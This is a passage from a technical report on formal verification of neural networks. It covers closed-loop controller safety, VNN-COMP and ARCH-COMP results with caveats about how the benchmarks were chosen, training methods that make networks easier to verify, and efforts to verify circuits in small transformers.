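Suppose the small network scored loan applications, x2 were the protected attribute and the bank approved scores above 1.2. The applicant (0.5, 0) would score 1 and be refused, while (0.5, 1) would score 1.5 and be approved, so this pair is a counterexample. Proving the property would not rule out all unfairness, because a network can discriminate through an input correlated with the protected attribute, such as a postcode. None of the 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list is about fairness, so the competition provides no evidence of how well verifiers handle it.

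### When the output affects the next input

A controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. A controller can follow a sensible rule at every step and still be unsafe over several steps.

Suppose x is a vehicle's signed distance from the centre of a lane, and at each step the controller outputs a move f(x) that takes the vehicle to x + f(x). A natural open-loop rule is that the vehicle must steer towards the centre, so f(x) < 0 whenever x > 0, and f(x) > 0 whenever x < 0. The controllers f(x) = −0.5x and f(x) = −2.5x both follow this rule everywhere.

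| Step | Position with f(x) = −0.5x | Position with f(x) = −2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −3.375 |

The second controller overshoots by more each time. If the lane ends at a distance of 2, the vehicle leaves it at the second step, even though a verifier would prove the steering rule for both controllers. Conversely, a verifier can find an open-loop counterexample in a state that the machine never reaches.

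Closed-loop safety is a property of the whole sequence. Let F(x, u) be the state that follows x when the controller's output is u. The claim is

for all starting states x_0 in X0 and all steps t up to T, x_t is not in the unsafe set U, where x_(t+1) = F(x_t, f(x_t)).

One way to prove safety for all future time is to find a property of a single step that guarantees it. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and must fall at every step:

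for all x in the region except the target, V(F(x, f(x))) < V(x).

In the lane example, V(x) = |x| works for the first controller, which halves the distance at each step, but not for the second, which multiplies it by 1.5.

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, models a drone flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables. The proposers trained both the controller and the Lyapunov function V, and the benchmark tests the stability condition on randomly chosen rings c1 < V(x) < c2. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results. It proved the condition on 68 rings and refuted it on 12, so the certificate fails in parts of the tested region. The proposers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Applying a proof to a real drone would require a bound on the difference between the network and those equations.

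Forward invariance is about remaining in a safe region without necessarily reaching a target. Suppose B(x) ≤ 0 marks the states that a certificate labels safe. The property is

for all x in the state space, if B(x) ≤ 0 then x meets the safety constraint and B(F(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

The cersyve benchmark tests whether a system that starts in a state labelled safe will always remain in states with that label, across the whole bounded state space. It combines the certificate, controller and system dynamics into one network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this property for 6 of the 12 problems and refuted it for the other 6. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so the refutations may mostly concern the earlier versions, but the published totals don't show which problems were refuted.

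### Following the system over time

If no certificate is available, a verifier can compute the set of states the system might reach at each step and check that none of them are unsafe. The main difficulty is that errors accumulate.

For positions from −1 to 1, the first lane controller's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these two ranges with interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. The error comes from treating the position and the controller's output as unrelated. A tool that keeps the formula x − 0.5x = 0.5x avoids this error.

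Closed-loop tools are therefore designed to preserve these relationships. For example, CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds for the network and combines them with Taylor models (polynomials with an added error interval) of the machine. It also splits the starting states into smaller boxes, as in branch and bound.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must remain at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's speed. All four tools proved this, but only for this manoeuvre and a narrow range of starting speeds.

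| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | Proven in 3.2 s | Proven in 2.9 s | Proven in 0.5 s |
| Airplane staying within limits | 2 s | Refuted in 6.8 s | Refuted in 6.1 s | Refuted in 1.9 s |
| Drone rising to a set height | 5 s | Proven in 33 s | Proven in 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | Unknown | Proven in 67 s | Proven in 825 s |
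| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Proven in 412 s | Proven in 135 s | Not proven |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | Proven in 2.3 s | Proven in 22 s | Proven in 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

These networks are much smaller than the largest ones in VNN-COMP. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Even so, small changes to the problem can prevent a tool from finding a proof. JuliaReach could verify the drone only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value from ±0.4 to ±0.004. There are six such values, so the verified set has a trillionth of the original volume. CORA reported a cart-pole controller as verified, but for starting ranges 40% as wide as the benchmark specifies.

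The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously, while the other three assume that it reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. On a single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other tools proved safety. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

The 2026 results were nearly the same as those of 2025, except that JuliaReach ran faster. The docking problem remained unsolved. Its dynamics are simple, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance.

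### The same networks with different pilots

Sasaki and colleagues also include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and three inputs: the relative altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder), the pilot's own climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The system gives a new advisory every second, which determines the network used next. The pilot then accelerates within a permitted range, which affects the next inputs.

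The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft. The property requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet after each of ten one-second steps, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. With three options per step, there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences. Instead of checking them all, CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed the pilot's behaviour in advance, as the benchmark allows, either to the middle option or to the option that brings the aircraft closest together at each step. The two tools' results agreed.

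| Initial descent | Pilot takes the middle option | Pilot takes the worst option at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proven | Proven |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proven | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the two columns have the same networks and starting states but different pilots. An open-loop check of the networks would give the same result for both pilots, so it could not detect this difference. The "proven" results are also weaker than the stated property, because choosing the worst option at each step does not always produce the worst sequence.

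The bottom two rows provide little information about the networks, because no controller could satisfy the property in either case. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft would descend 57 feet in two seconds. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark permits, a third of gravity, reduces this by only 21.5 feet, so the vertical distance would be at most 97.5 feet whatever the networks advised. At 25.5 feet per second, the same calculation gives at most 99.5 feet from the closest starting height.

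The ten steps also end too early to show whether the aircraft avoid each other. The horizontal timer starts at 25 seconds and still has 15 seconds left when the check stops. Because the aircraft are still horizontally separated at that point, a refuted case is not necessarily a near collision, and a proven case does not show that they will pass safely.

### VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP had 25 open-loop benchmarks in 2025. The 16 that received votes from at least half of the teams formed the regular track, and the other 9 went into an extended track. Each team chose one of several cloud machines of equal cost and set its tool's parameters before the organisers published the final problems. Tools earned no bonus for speed.

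Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's, so the highest possible total on the regular track is 1,600. This table shows the number of accepted verdicts, including some from SobolBox and NNV that are not sound proofs.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
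| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

The scoring gives every benchmark equal weight, so one problem in cersyve, which has 12 problems, affects the total 90 times as much as one in safeNLP, which has 1,080. This is partly why nnenum solved more problems than NNV but scored lower.

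The ranking covers only the tools that entered, and it can change quickly. In 2024, Marabou came third and NeuralSAT last of eight (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2025, Marabou did not compete and NeuralSAT came second. But α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who belong to its team.

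The next table gives α,β-CROWN's outcomes on a selection of benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Property | Inputs | Parameters | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advisory rules | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft components | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| nn4sys | Bounded error, monotonicity | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
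| Power grid | Limited constraint violations | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| cersyve | Forward invariance | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov stability | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Same class within an embedding box | 30 | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Robustness | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robustness | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
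| TinyImageNet | Robustness | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ViT | Robustness | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet16 | Robustness to changes in selected pixels | 1–150,528 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A verifier also solves a problem when it shows that the property is false, so a high solved share does not mean that the networks are safe. α,β-CROWN showed that the property was false in 96% of the traffic-sign problems. It solved every safeNLP problem and found violations in 60% of them. The safeNLP networks classify medical queries and questions to chatbots, and the proposers had trained them specifically to resist such violations.

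The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of those on the ViT networks, which have fewer than 80,000. Some VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, while every ViT problem allows the whole image to change and involves operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve on the regular track involved images. Of these, 71 were from CIFAR-100, 25 from TinyImageNet, 27 from another set of image classifiers and one from the MetaRoom benchmark of camera movements.

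### Why these shares don't predict general success

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 problems on the regular track. This is not an estimate of how often it would succeed on a new network, because the proposers selected and modified the problems in several ways.

Leaving easy properties out of a benchmark makes the share that verifiers settle look lower. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that basic CROWN could already verify. Suppose that a simple method proves 600 out of 1,000 properties, an attack refutes another 250, and a full verifier settles 90 of the remaining 150. The verifier would score 60% on a benchmark made only from those 150 properties, although the three methods together settle 94% of the original set.

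Other choices make the share look higher. Teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and have a reason to prefer those their tools support. On the extended track, α,β-CROWN's results add up to 606 solved problems out of 749, or 81%. Proposers also simplify networks that current tools can't handle. For instance, the object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one.

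In synthetic benchmarks, the proposers choose the proportion of true properties. The sat-relu benchmark has 50 true and 50 false properties because its author generated equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable logic formulas. All the properties in SoundnessBench are false by design. These benchmarks are useful for finding errors in verifiers, but their proportions don't show how often properties hold for trained networks.

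Most teams tune their tools for each benchmark. For example, PyRAT and NNV change methods to suit the problems. NeuralSAT solved about 90% of the regular problems without tuning, which suggests that good results don't require it. But on nn4sys, NeuralSAT solved 120 problems while α,β-CROWN solved all 194. An engineer with a new type of network might have to spend time finding suitable settings to get comparable results.

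Many of the benchmarks also come from the competitors. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 25, so the benchmarks partly reflect one group's research interests. These seven did not always favour the team's tool, since two of them, CIFAR-100 and ViT, are among the benchmarks where it left the most problems unsolved.

Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the 2026 competition would follow similar procedures, and Ladner and colleagues confirm that tool authors again supplied their own parameters. The shares of problems solved in 2026 therefore need the same caution.

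### Whether the proven property is the intended one

Local robustness is a substitute for a classifier's correctness on every input, which is the property people usually want. The two can conflict near a real boundary between classes.

Suppose a classifier reports whether a car is exceeding 50 km/h and gives the correct answer for every speed. Checking local robustness at 49.9 with ε = 0.2 covers speeds from 49.7 to 50.1. The correct answer changes at 50, so the verifier reports a counterexample. This is a false positive, because the network violates the formal property without making a mistake. A correct classifier fails the check at every speed within 0.2 km/h of the boundary.

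The speed classifier's boundary is known, so one could exclude these cases or reduce ε near it. For photographs or sentences, no formula specifies where the correct answer changes, so researchers choose an ε small enough that a person would probably not notice the difference. Making ε smaller reduces the number of false positives, but the proofs cover fewer inputs. Casadio and colleagues found the same conflict with sentences, where the box around a question can include a rephrasing that should have a different label.

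A robustness proof can also hold for a network that gives wrong answers. If the property only requires the network to keep its original answer, a classifier that always reports "under 50" passes at every speed. Requiring the correct label prevents this at inputs whose label is known, but does not establish the network's accuracy elsewhere. α,β-CROWN proved 125 robustness properties for the two ViT networks, which misclassify about 40% of ordinary test images.

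More specific rules can also allow bad behaviour. An ACAS Xu network that advised "clear of conflict" in every state would satisfy property 6 but give no protection against collisions, so other properties have to exclude this behaviour. In the object-detection benchmark, the network predicts 845 boxes per image, and the property holds if at least one still identifies the original object with enough confidence. The network could report several objects that aren't there without violating it.

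Some properties use another network to check the output. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance. Measuring the distance in the picture directly would be difficult, so a second network estimates it, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. If both networks make the same error, the verifier can prove the property even though the vehicle in the picture is at the wrong distance.

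## Changing a network so that it can be verified

Engineers can sometimes make a proof feasible by changing the network instead of the verifier. The result is a verification-friendly form, a version of the network whose training, operations or number format reduces the computation needed for proofs.

One approach keeps the architecture and changes the training, so that the finished weights give tight bounds. Another uses piecewise linear operations in place of those that verifiers handle badly. Engineers can also build the network from parts simple enough to write as logic or list in a table. Any of these changes can make the network less accurate, so engineers need to weigh the lost accuracy against the proofs each change makes possible.

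### Training against the worst case

Certified training reduces an upper bound on a network's worst error anywhere in a box around each training example, whereas ordinary training reduces only the error on the example itself. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the correct class's logit and upper bounds on the others. It then calculates the error as if the network had output those bounds.

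Suppose a two-class classifier is correct when its margin h is positive, and training selects one of two formulas for h. The table compares the formulas at the training example (1, 1).

| Formula | Margin at (1, 1) | Lowest margin if each input changes by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| h = x1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either formula at this example, but IBP favours h = x1.

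In deeper networks, interval bounds are loose, and training against them can reduce accuracy without making the network safer. The small network from earlier has a true maximum of 2 on the square, but its interval bound is 4. If the limit on the output were 2.5, the network would already meet it, but training could still multiply the output weights by 0.625 to bring the interval bound down to 2.5. This would lower the true maximum to 1.25, half the limit.

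Tighter bounds reduce this problem but take longer to compute at every training step. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) uses zonotopes instead of intervals and trains the network to produce smaller output sets. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that certify a controller as safe, training and verifying them at the same time.

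Certified training can also make a network easy to verify with one method but not with others. In an early example, Raghunathan and colleagues found that their bounds proved much less about networks trained for another group's bounds, and vice versa.

### Training neurons not to switch

A complete verifier has to split on unstable neurons, so another option is to train the network to have fewer of them. This approach comes from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, they add a penalty to the training error:

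−tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, and the penalty is close to −1 because the product of l and u is positive. If they have opposite signs and are far from zero, the penalty is close to 1.

Suppose training can add a bias b to the first neuron of the small network, so that h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + b).

| b | Range of the neuron's input | Penalty |
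|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 0.995 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0.964 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | −0.762 |

At b = 2 the neuron is always on, so the verifier has to check two sign cases instead of four. But the neuron now computes x1 + x2 + 2 everywhere on the square, which removes one of the network's two bends. A network with too few bends can't fit complicated data.

Before adding this penalty, Xiao and colleagues tried simpler changes on a handwritten-digit classifier. They pushed many weights to zero, which removes variables from the verifier's linear programs. They also removed ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off in the training data. The table shows the effect of adding each change to the ones above it, when each pixel can vary by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

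| Training | Test accuracy | Proven robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The first row covers 100 images with an hour for each, and the others cover 10,000 images with two minutes for each. Even with far less time, the verifier proved robustness for over four times the share of images, and the network's accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percentage points.

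The stability penalty then made verification of the digit classifiers another 4 to 13 times faster. A heavier penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The trade was worse on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each cell below gives the result without the stability penalty, then with it.

| Images and box size | Test accuracy | Proven robust |
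|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

At 2/255, the classifier's accuracy fell by 3.5 points, while the share of images proven robust rose by only 0.4 points. At 8/255, the proven share nearly tripled because robustness became easier to prove, but the network did not become more robust. The share of images it still classified correctly under attack, an upper limit on the share that could be robust, fell from 31% to 27%.

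Making the network larger made it harder to verify. For digits at 0.3, a larger network with the penalty resisted attacks on 93.25% of images instead of 92.05%, but the proven share dropped from 80.68% to 59.60% because the verifier was slower on the larger network.

Xiao and colleagues also list results from a method by Mirman and colleagues that trains directly against computed bounds. On photographs at close to 8/255, it reached 54% accuracy with 35% of images proven, both higher than with the stability penalty. The comparison is rough because the Mirman figures cover only 500 images and a slightly smaller box.

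### Three training methods in one benchmark

The 2025 competition included a benchmark to test training methods. The team behind the verifier CORA took one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and trained it on three image datasets using ordinary training, IBP and set-based training. The benchmark used short time limits to favour networks that are quick to verify. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 180 properties, refuted 131 and left 27 unsolved.

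The results don't include the training method for each problem, so they can't be used to rank the three methods, but they suggest that the choice of method made a large difference. Among the first 60 problems, verifiers proved 19 of the 20 that fall at every third position and none of the other 40. One would expect this pattern if the list rotates through three networks, one for each method, and one of them is far easier to verify. On the remaining 120 problems, α,β-CROWN proved only three properties, so whatever helped on the first 60 did not have the same effect on the rest.

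### Replacing curved functions with straight pieces

Training can make ReLUs stable, but transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain operations that aren't piecewise linear. Somani replaced several of these operations in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is a smooth curve, which a verifier can only approximate. Somani instead used leaky ReLU, which consists of two linear pieces.

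Softmax is part of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens. Softmax does the conversion with exponentials and a division. Sparsemax does it with subtraction and ReLUs:

weight of token i = max(0, s_i − τ),

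where s_i is the token's score and τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.4. With τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. Softmax would give about 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13.

Now let the second score s2 vary while the other two stay fixed. The weight of the first token follows three straight lines:

- If s2 is at most 0, the weight is 1.
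- If s2 is between 0 and 2, the weight is 1 − s2/2.
- If s2 is at least 2, the weight is 0.

Sparsemax therefore replaces the exponentials and the division with case splits. The number of cases can still be large, because each non-empty set of tokens that might have positive weights is a separate case. Three tokens allow 7 such sets, and 20 allow over a million. In practice the sets may be small. In the 8,000-parameter model described earlier, the heads that Somani examined gave positive weight to an average of 1.33 tokens.

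### Program heads

Attention with sparsemax is still not piecewise linear, because its scores are products. Each score is the dot product of the query of the token being updated and the key of a token it can attend to, and both depend on the input. If a query and a key were both equal to a single input x, the score would be x², which no finite number of straight pieces can match. The weighted average also contains products, since the weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input.

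Somani avoids these products with a *program head*, an attention head in which a short explicit rule replaces the learned choice of positions. The rule, such as "read from the most recent quotation mark", can depend only on the identities and positions of the tokens. The head still has learned weights for what it copies from the chosen position and how it adds the result to the rest of the network.

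For any one prompt, the rule selects the same positions, so the head becomes a fixed linear function of the values at those positions. This works only when the tokens are known, so it suits a domain that is a finite list of prompts. It would be less useful for a claim in which the tokens vary.

### Removing normalization

Layer normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents each token. It subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on the input, so a verifier has to handle both the square root used to compute it and the division.

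If layer normalization divides by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation of its inputs, it becomes linear, and engineers can merge it into the weights of the next layer. This changes the network's output, so the network needs more training to adjust. For example, without its learned scale and shift, standard layer normalization turns both (1, 3) and (1, 5) into (−1, 1). With a fixed divisor of 1, (1, 3) still becomes (−1, 1), but (1, 5) becomes (−2, 2).

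Baroni and colleagues had already removed layer normalization from ordinary GPT-2 models in this way. Somani did the same to a version with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, replacing its 25 normalizations one after another during the first 3,400 of 5,000 extra training steps. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower is better for both.

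| Model | Loss on web text | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax, GELU, layer normalization) | 3.1340 | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 55.72 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 57.19 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, no normalization | 3.2056 | 52.51 |
| BandNorm in place of layer normalization | 3.3180 | 61.89 |

Somani highlights that removing all 25 normalizations increased the loss by only 0.0087, the difference between the third and fourth rows. Together, the changes increased the loss by 0.0716 over the baseline, and nearly all of that increase came from sparsemax. The model's perplexity on web text rose from about 23.0 to 24.7.

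Even 0.0087 may be too low, because the model without normalization was trained for 5,000 more steps than the model it came from. Somani says the extra training may explain the new model's better score on WikiText-103, and it could also have lowered the loss on web text. A fairer test would give the original model the same extra steps.

Before removing normalization, Somani tried to replace it with a piecewise linear operation called BandNorm. BandNorm subtracts the average, limits the total size of the positive and negative parts separately, and recombines them. It was the best of several replacements that Somani trained from scratch, but it reduced accuracy far more than removing normalization did.

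BandNorm also complicated the proofs. Somani wanted to show that small changes to the model's final internal values would not change its answer. The verifier first had to prove that all these changes stayed within one linear piece of BandNorm. For one version of the 8,000-parameter model, the verifier could not prove this for 64 of the 128 inputs on each of two tasks, even with changes as small as 0.001. It also found no change that altered an answer, so the verdict for those inputs was "unknown".

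The failure was partly a limitation of the verifier, since a method that split the problem at the boundary could have checked the linear pieces separately. It also depended on the training run, because an earlier model with the same intended design had passed. With the normalization removed, the same checks succeeded at every size Somani tested, up to 0.01.

### How much smaller the encoding becomes

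Somani also counted the assertions, or individual constraints, that the solver needed for circuits from the small model. These circuits choose a closing quotation mark. An edge is a connection between two components of a circuit.

| Circuit | Assertions per edge | Products of queries and keys? | All properties proven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BandNorm | about 113,000 | Yes | No |
| Without normalization | about 66,000 | Yes | Yes |
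| With program heads | about 31,000 | No | Yes |

The circuits in the first two rows have the same five edges, so comparing them directly shows the effect of removing normalization. Somani extracted the program-head circuit separately, and it has different edges, so the last comparison is less exact.

Solving time depends on the kind of constraint as well as the number of assertions, so an encoding with half as many assertions and no products may take less than half as long to solve. At GPT-2 scale, where each token has 768 internal values, Somani found the products intractable even after removing normalization. The quote-closing circuit that Somani eventually verified at that scale therefore needed a program head.

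### Vision transformers with fewer changes

The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition still use softmax, but the α,β-CROWN team made them small and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Batch normalization is linear once the network is trained, because it uses averages and standard deviations fixed during training.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
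| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Training | Against attacks | Against attacks, with a small IBP term |
| Box size in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Test accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

In the earlier results, α,β-CROWN could not settle 75 of the 200 properties. These networks still contain exponentials and products, which a verifier can only bound approximately. These operations make the networks closer to ordinary transformers than Somani's circuits are, but the proofs are harder even at two or three layers.

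Comparing the two networks doesn't show whether the IBP term helped, because they also differ in depth, image patch size and the box size used for training.

### Networks with binary weights

In a binarized network, weights and often activations can only be −1 or 1. Multiplying by a weight then either keeps a value or flips its sign, so the output of a neuron with binary inputs depends only on how many inputs match their weights. With five inputs, for example, the output is 1 if at least three match and −1 otherwise. A solver can encode this as counting and logic, with no real-valued multiplication.

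The restriction can be hard to keep up throughout a network. Kaulen and colleagues give these figures for the three traffic-sign classifiers described earlier.

| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

The two more accurate networks use batch normalization, which adds a few real numbers. The fully binary network is about 14 points less accurate, although part of that difference may come from its smaller images and different architecture. The benchmark has no ordinary network for comparison, so how much accuracy binarization loses in total is unknown.

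α,β-CROWN refuted nearly all of the robustness properties of the networks with binary weights and proved none. One reason may be that a binary activation jumps from −1 to 1 as its input crosses zero, so a tiny change to an image can flip a neuron's output. Binarization makes a network easier to encode, but it doesn't make the network robust or remove the worst-case difficulty described earlier.

### Logic gates and truth tables

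Logic-gate networks go further and have no weighted sums at all. Each neuron reads two bits and applies a gate such as AND, OR or XOR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and training chooses one for each neuron. The finished network is already a logical formula, so a solver for logic problems can check it directly. For c = a AND b, the solver needs only three clauses:

- a, or not c
- b, or not c
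- c, or not a, or not b.

Truth-table networks allow more complicated units but limit how many bits each one can read. Suppose a unit reads three bits and returns 1 when 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6c is greater than 0.4. Running it on all eight combinations shows that it returns 1 only when a and b are both 1, or when at least one of them is 1 and c is 0. The verifier can use this rule instead of the weights.

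This applies enumeration to each unit instead of the whole network. A unit with 6 input bits has 64 rows in its table, while one with 30 has over a billion, so the units have to stay small. The verifier must still work out how the units combine, which can be a hard logic problem. Both designs also require binary inputs, so a photograph or sensor reading has to be converted to bits first, which can discard information.

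None of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition uses logic-gate or truth-table networks, so the results can't be used to compare these designs with ReLU networks in accuracy or ease of verification.

### Two-level lattices

A two-level lattice network keeps continuous inputs but has a simple structure. It computes a list of linear functions, takes the minimum within selected groups of them, and then the maximum of those minimums. These networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces.

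The small network can be written as

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

Here each group contains a single function, so no minimums are needed. The maximum is at most 2.5 if every function in the list is at most 2.5. Over the square, the functions' largest values are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2 without any splitting. The same network written with ReLUs had a linear bound of 3.

With larger groups, verifying an upper limit c on the output still requires only one linear program per group. Each program determines whether there is an input at which every function in the group exceeds c. If no group has such an input, the limit holds.

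The disadvantage is that the list of functions can be very long. Twenty chained copies of the tent map from earlier use 40 ReLUs but have 1,048,576 linear pieces, each with a different formula, and a lattice would have to list every formula.

The competition's lattice benchmark uses randomly generated networks, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Its proposer rewrote these networks as ordinary ReLU networks because many tools accept only that form, but the rewriting hides the structure that makes them easy to check. Even so, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA each solved all 32 problems, while nnenum solved 18 and NNV solved 17.

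### Whether anyone would use the altered network

A proof about the altered network guarantees nothing for people who continue to use the original. Somani accepts this and describes the verified GPT-2-scale model as a constructed object, not the unmodified model.

One reply is that engineers can deploy the altered network if it performs well enough. This reply is most convincing when they make the change during training, because there may be no earlier network to replace. An engineer who needs a digit classifier can choose the one with 98.68% accuracy and more proofs over the one with 98.94% accuracy.

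The reply is weaker when the loss of accuracy is large. With boxes of 8/255, the stability penalty raised the number of proven photographs from 709 to 2,027 out of 10,000, but the network correctly classified about 1,000 fewer unaltered photographs. Few applications could accept a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time, regardless of what can be proven about its other answers.

For language models, the evidence is too limited to settle the question. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 23.0 to 24.7, but Somani did not test the final model on a broad set of practical tasks. The model was also far smaller than the ones companies deploy today, so the experiment does not show whether the loss in performance would stay small at that scale.

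It may be possible to change less of the model. Somani suggests that program heads could also work in ordinary models trained with softmax, because the verifier encodes only the circuit. This would avoid most of the measured increase in loss, but Somani has not yet tested it.

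## Circuits checked over a declared set of prompts

Researchers usually work out what a circuit does by running the model on examples and removing components to see what changes. An explanation that fits those examples may still fail on other inputs it is meant to cover. The alternative is to check the circuit on every prompt in a finite list. The most direct test of this approach is Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the source of the altered GPT-2-scale model described above. Somani, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, has released the code and a verification record for each input so that others can repeat the checks.

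Somani fixes the list of prompts before the checks begin and limits every claim to that list, which makes it a declared domain. The prompts are for the quote-closing task mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* gives a Python example in which 'hello' has to end with a single quotation mark and "hello" with a double one. The model only needs to remember which mark opened the string and repeat it. A second task is the same but uses brackets.

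*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model, trained with most of its weights at zero, that closes strings almost perfectly using a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, produces one signal that a token is a quotation mark and another for the type of mark. Attention then reads these signals. Somani's final circuit has the same general form, but it is claimed to work on every prompt in the list.

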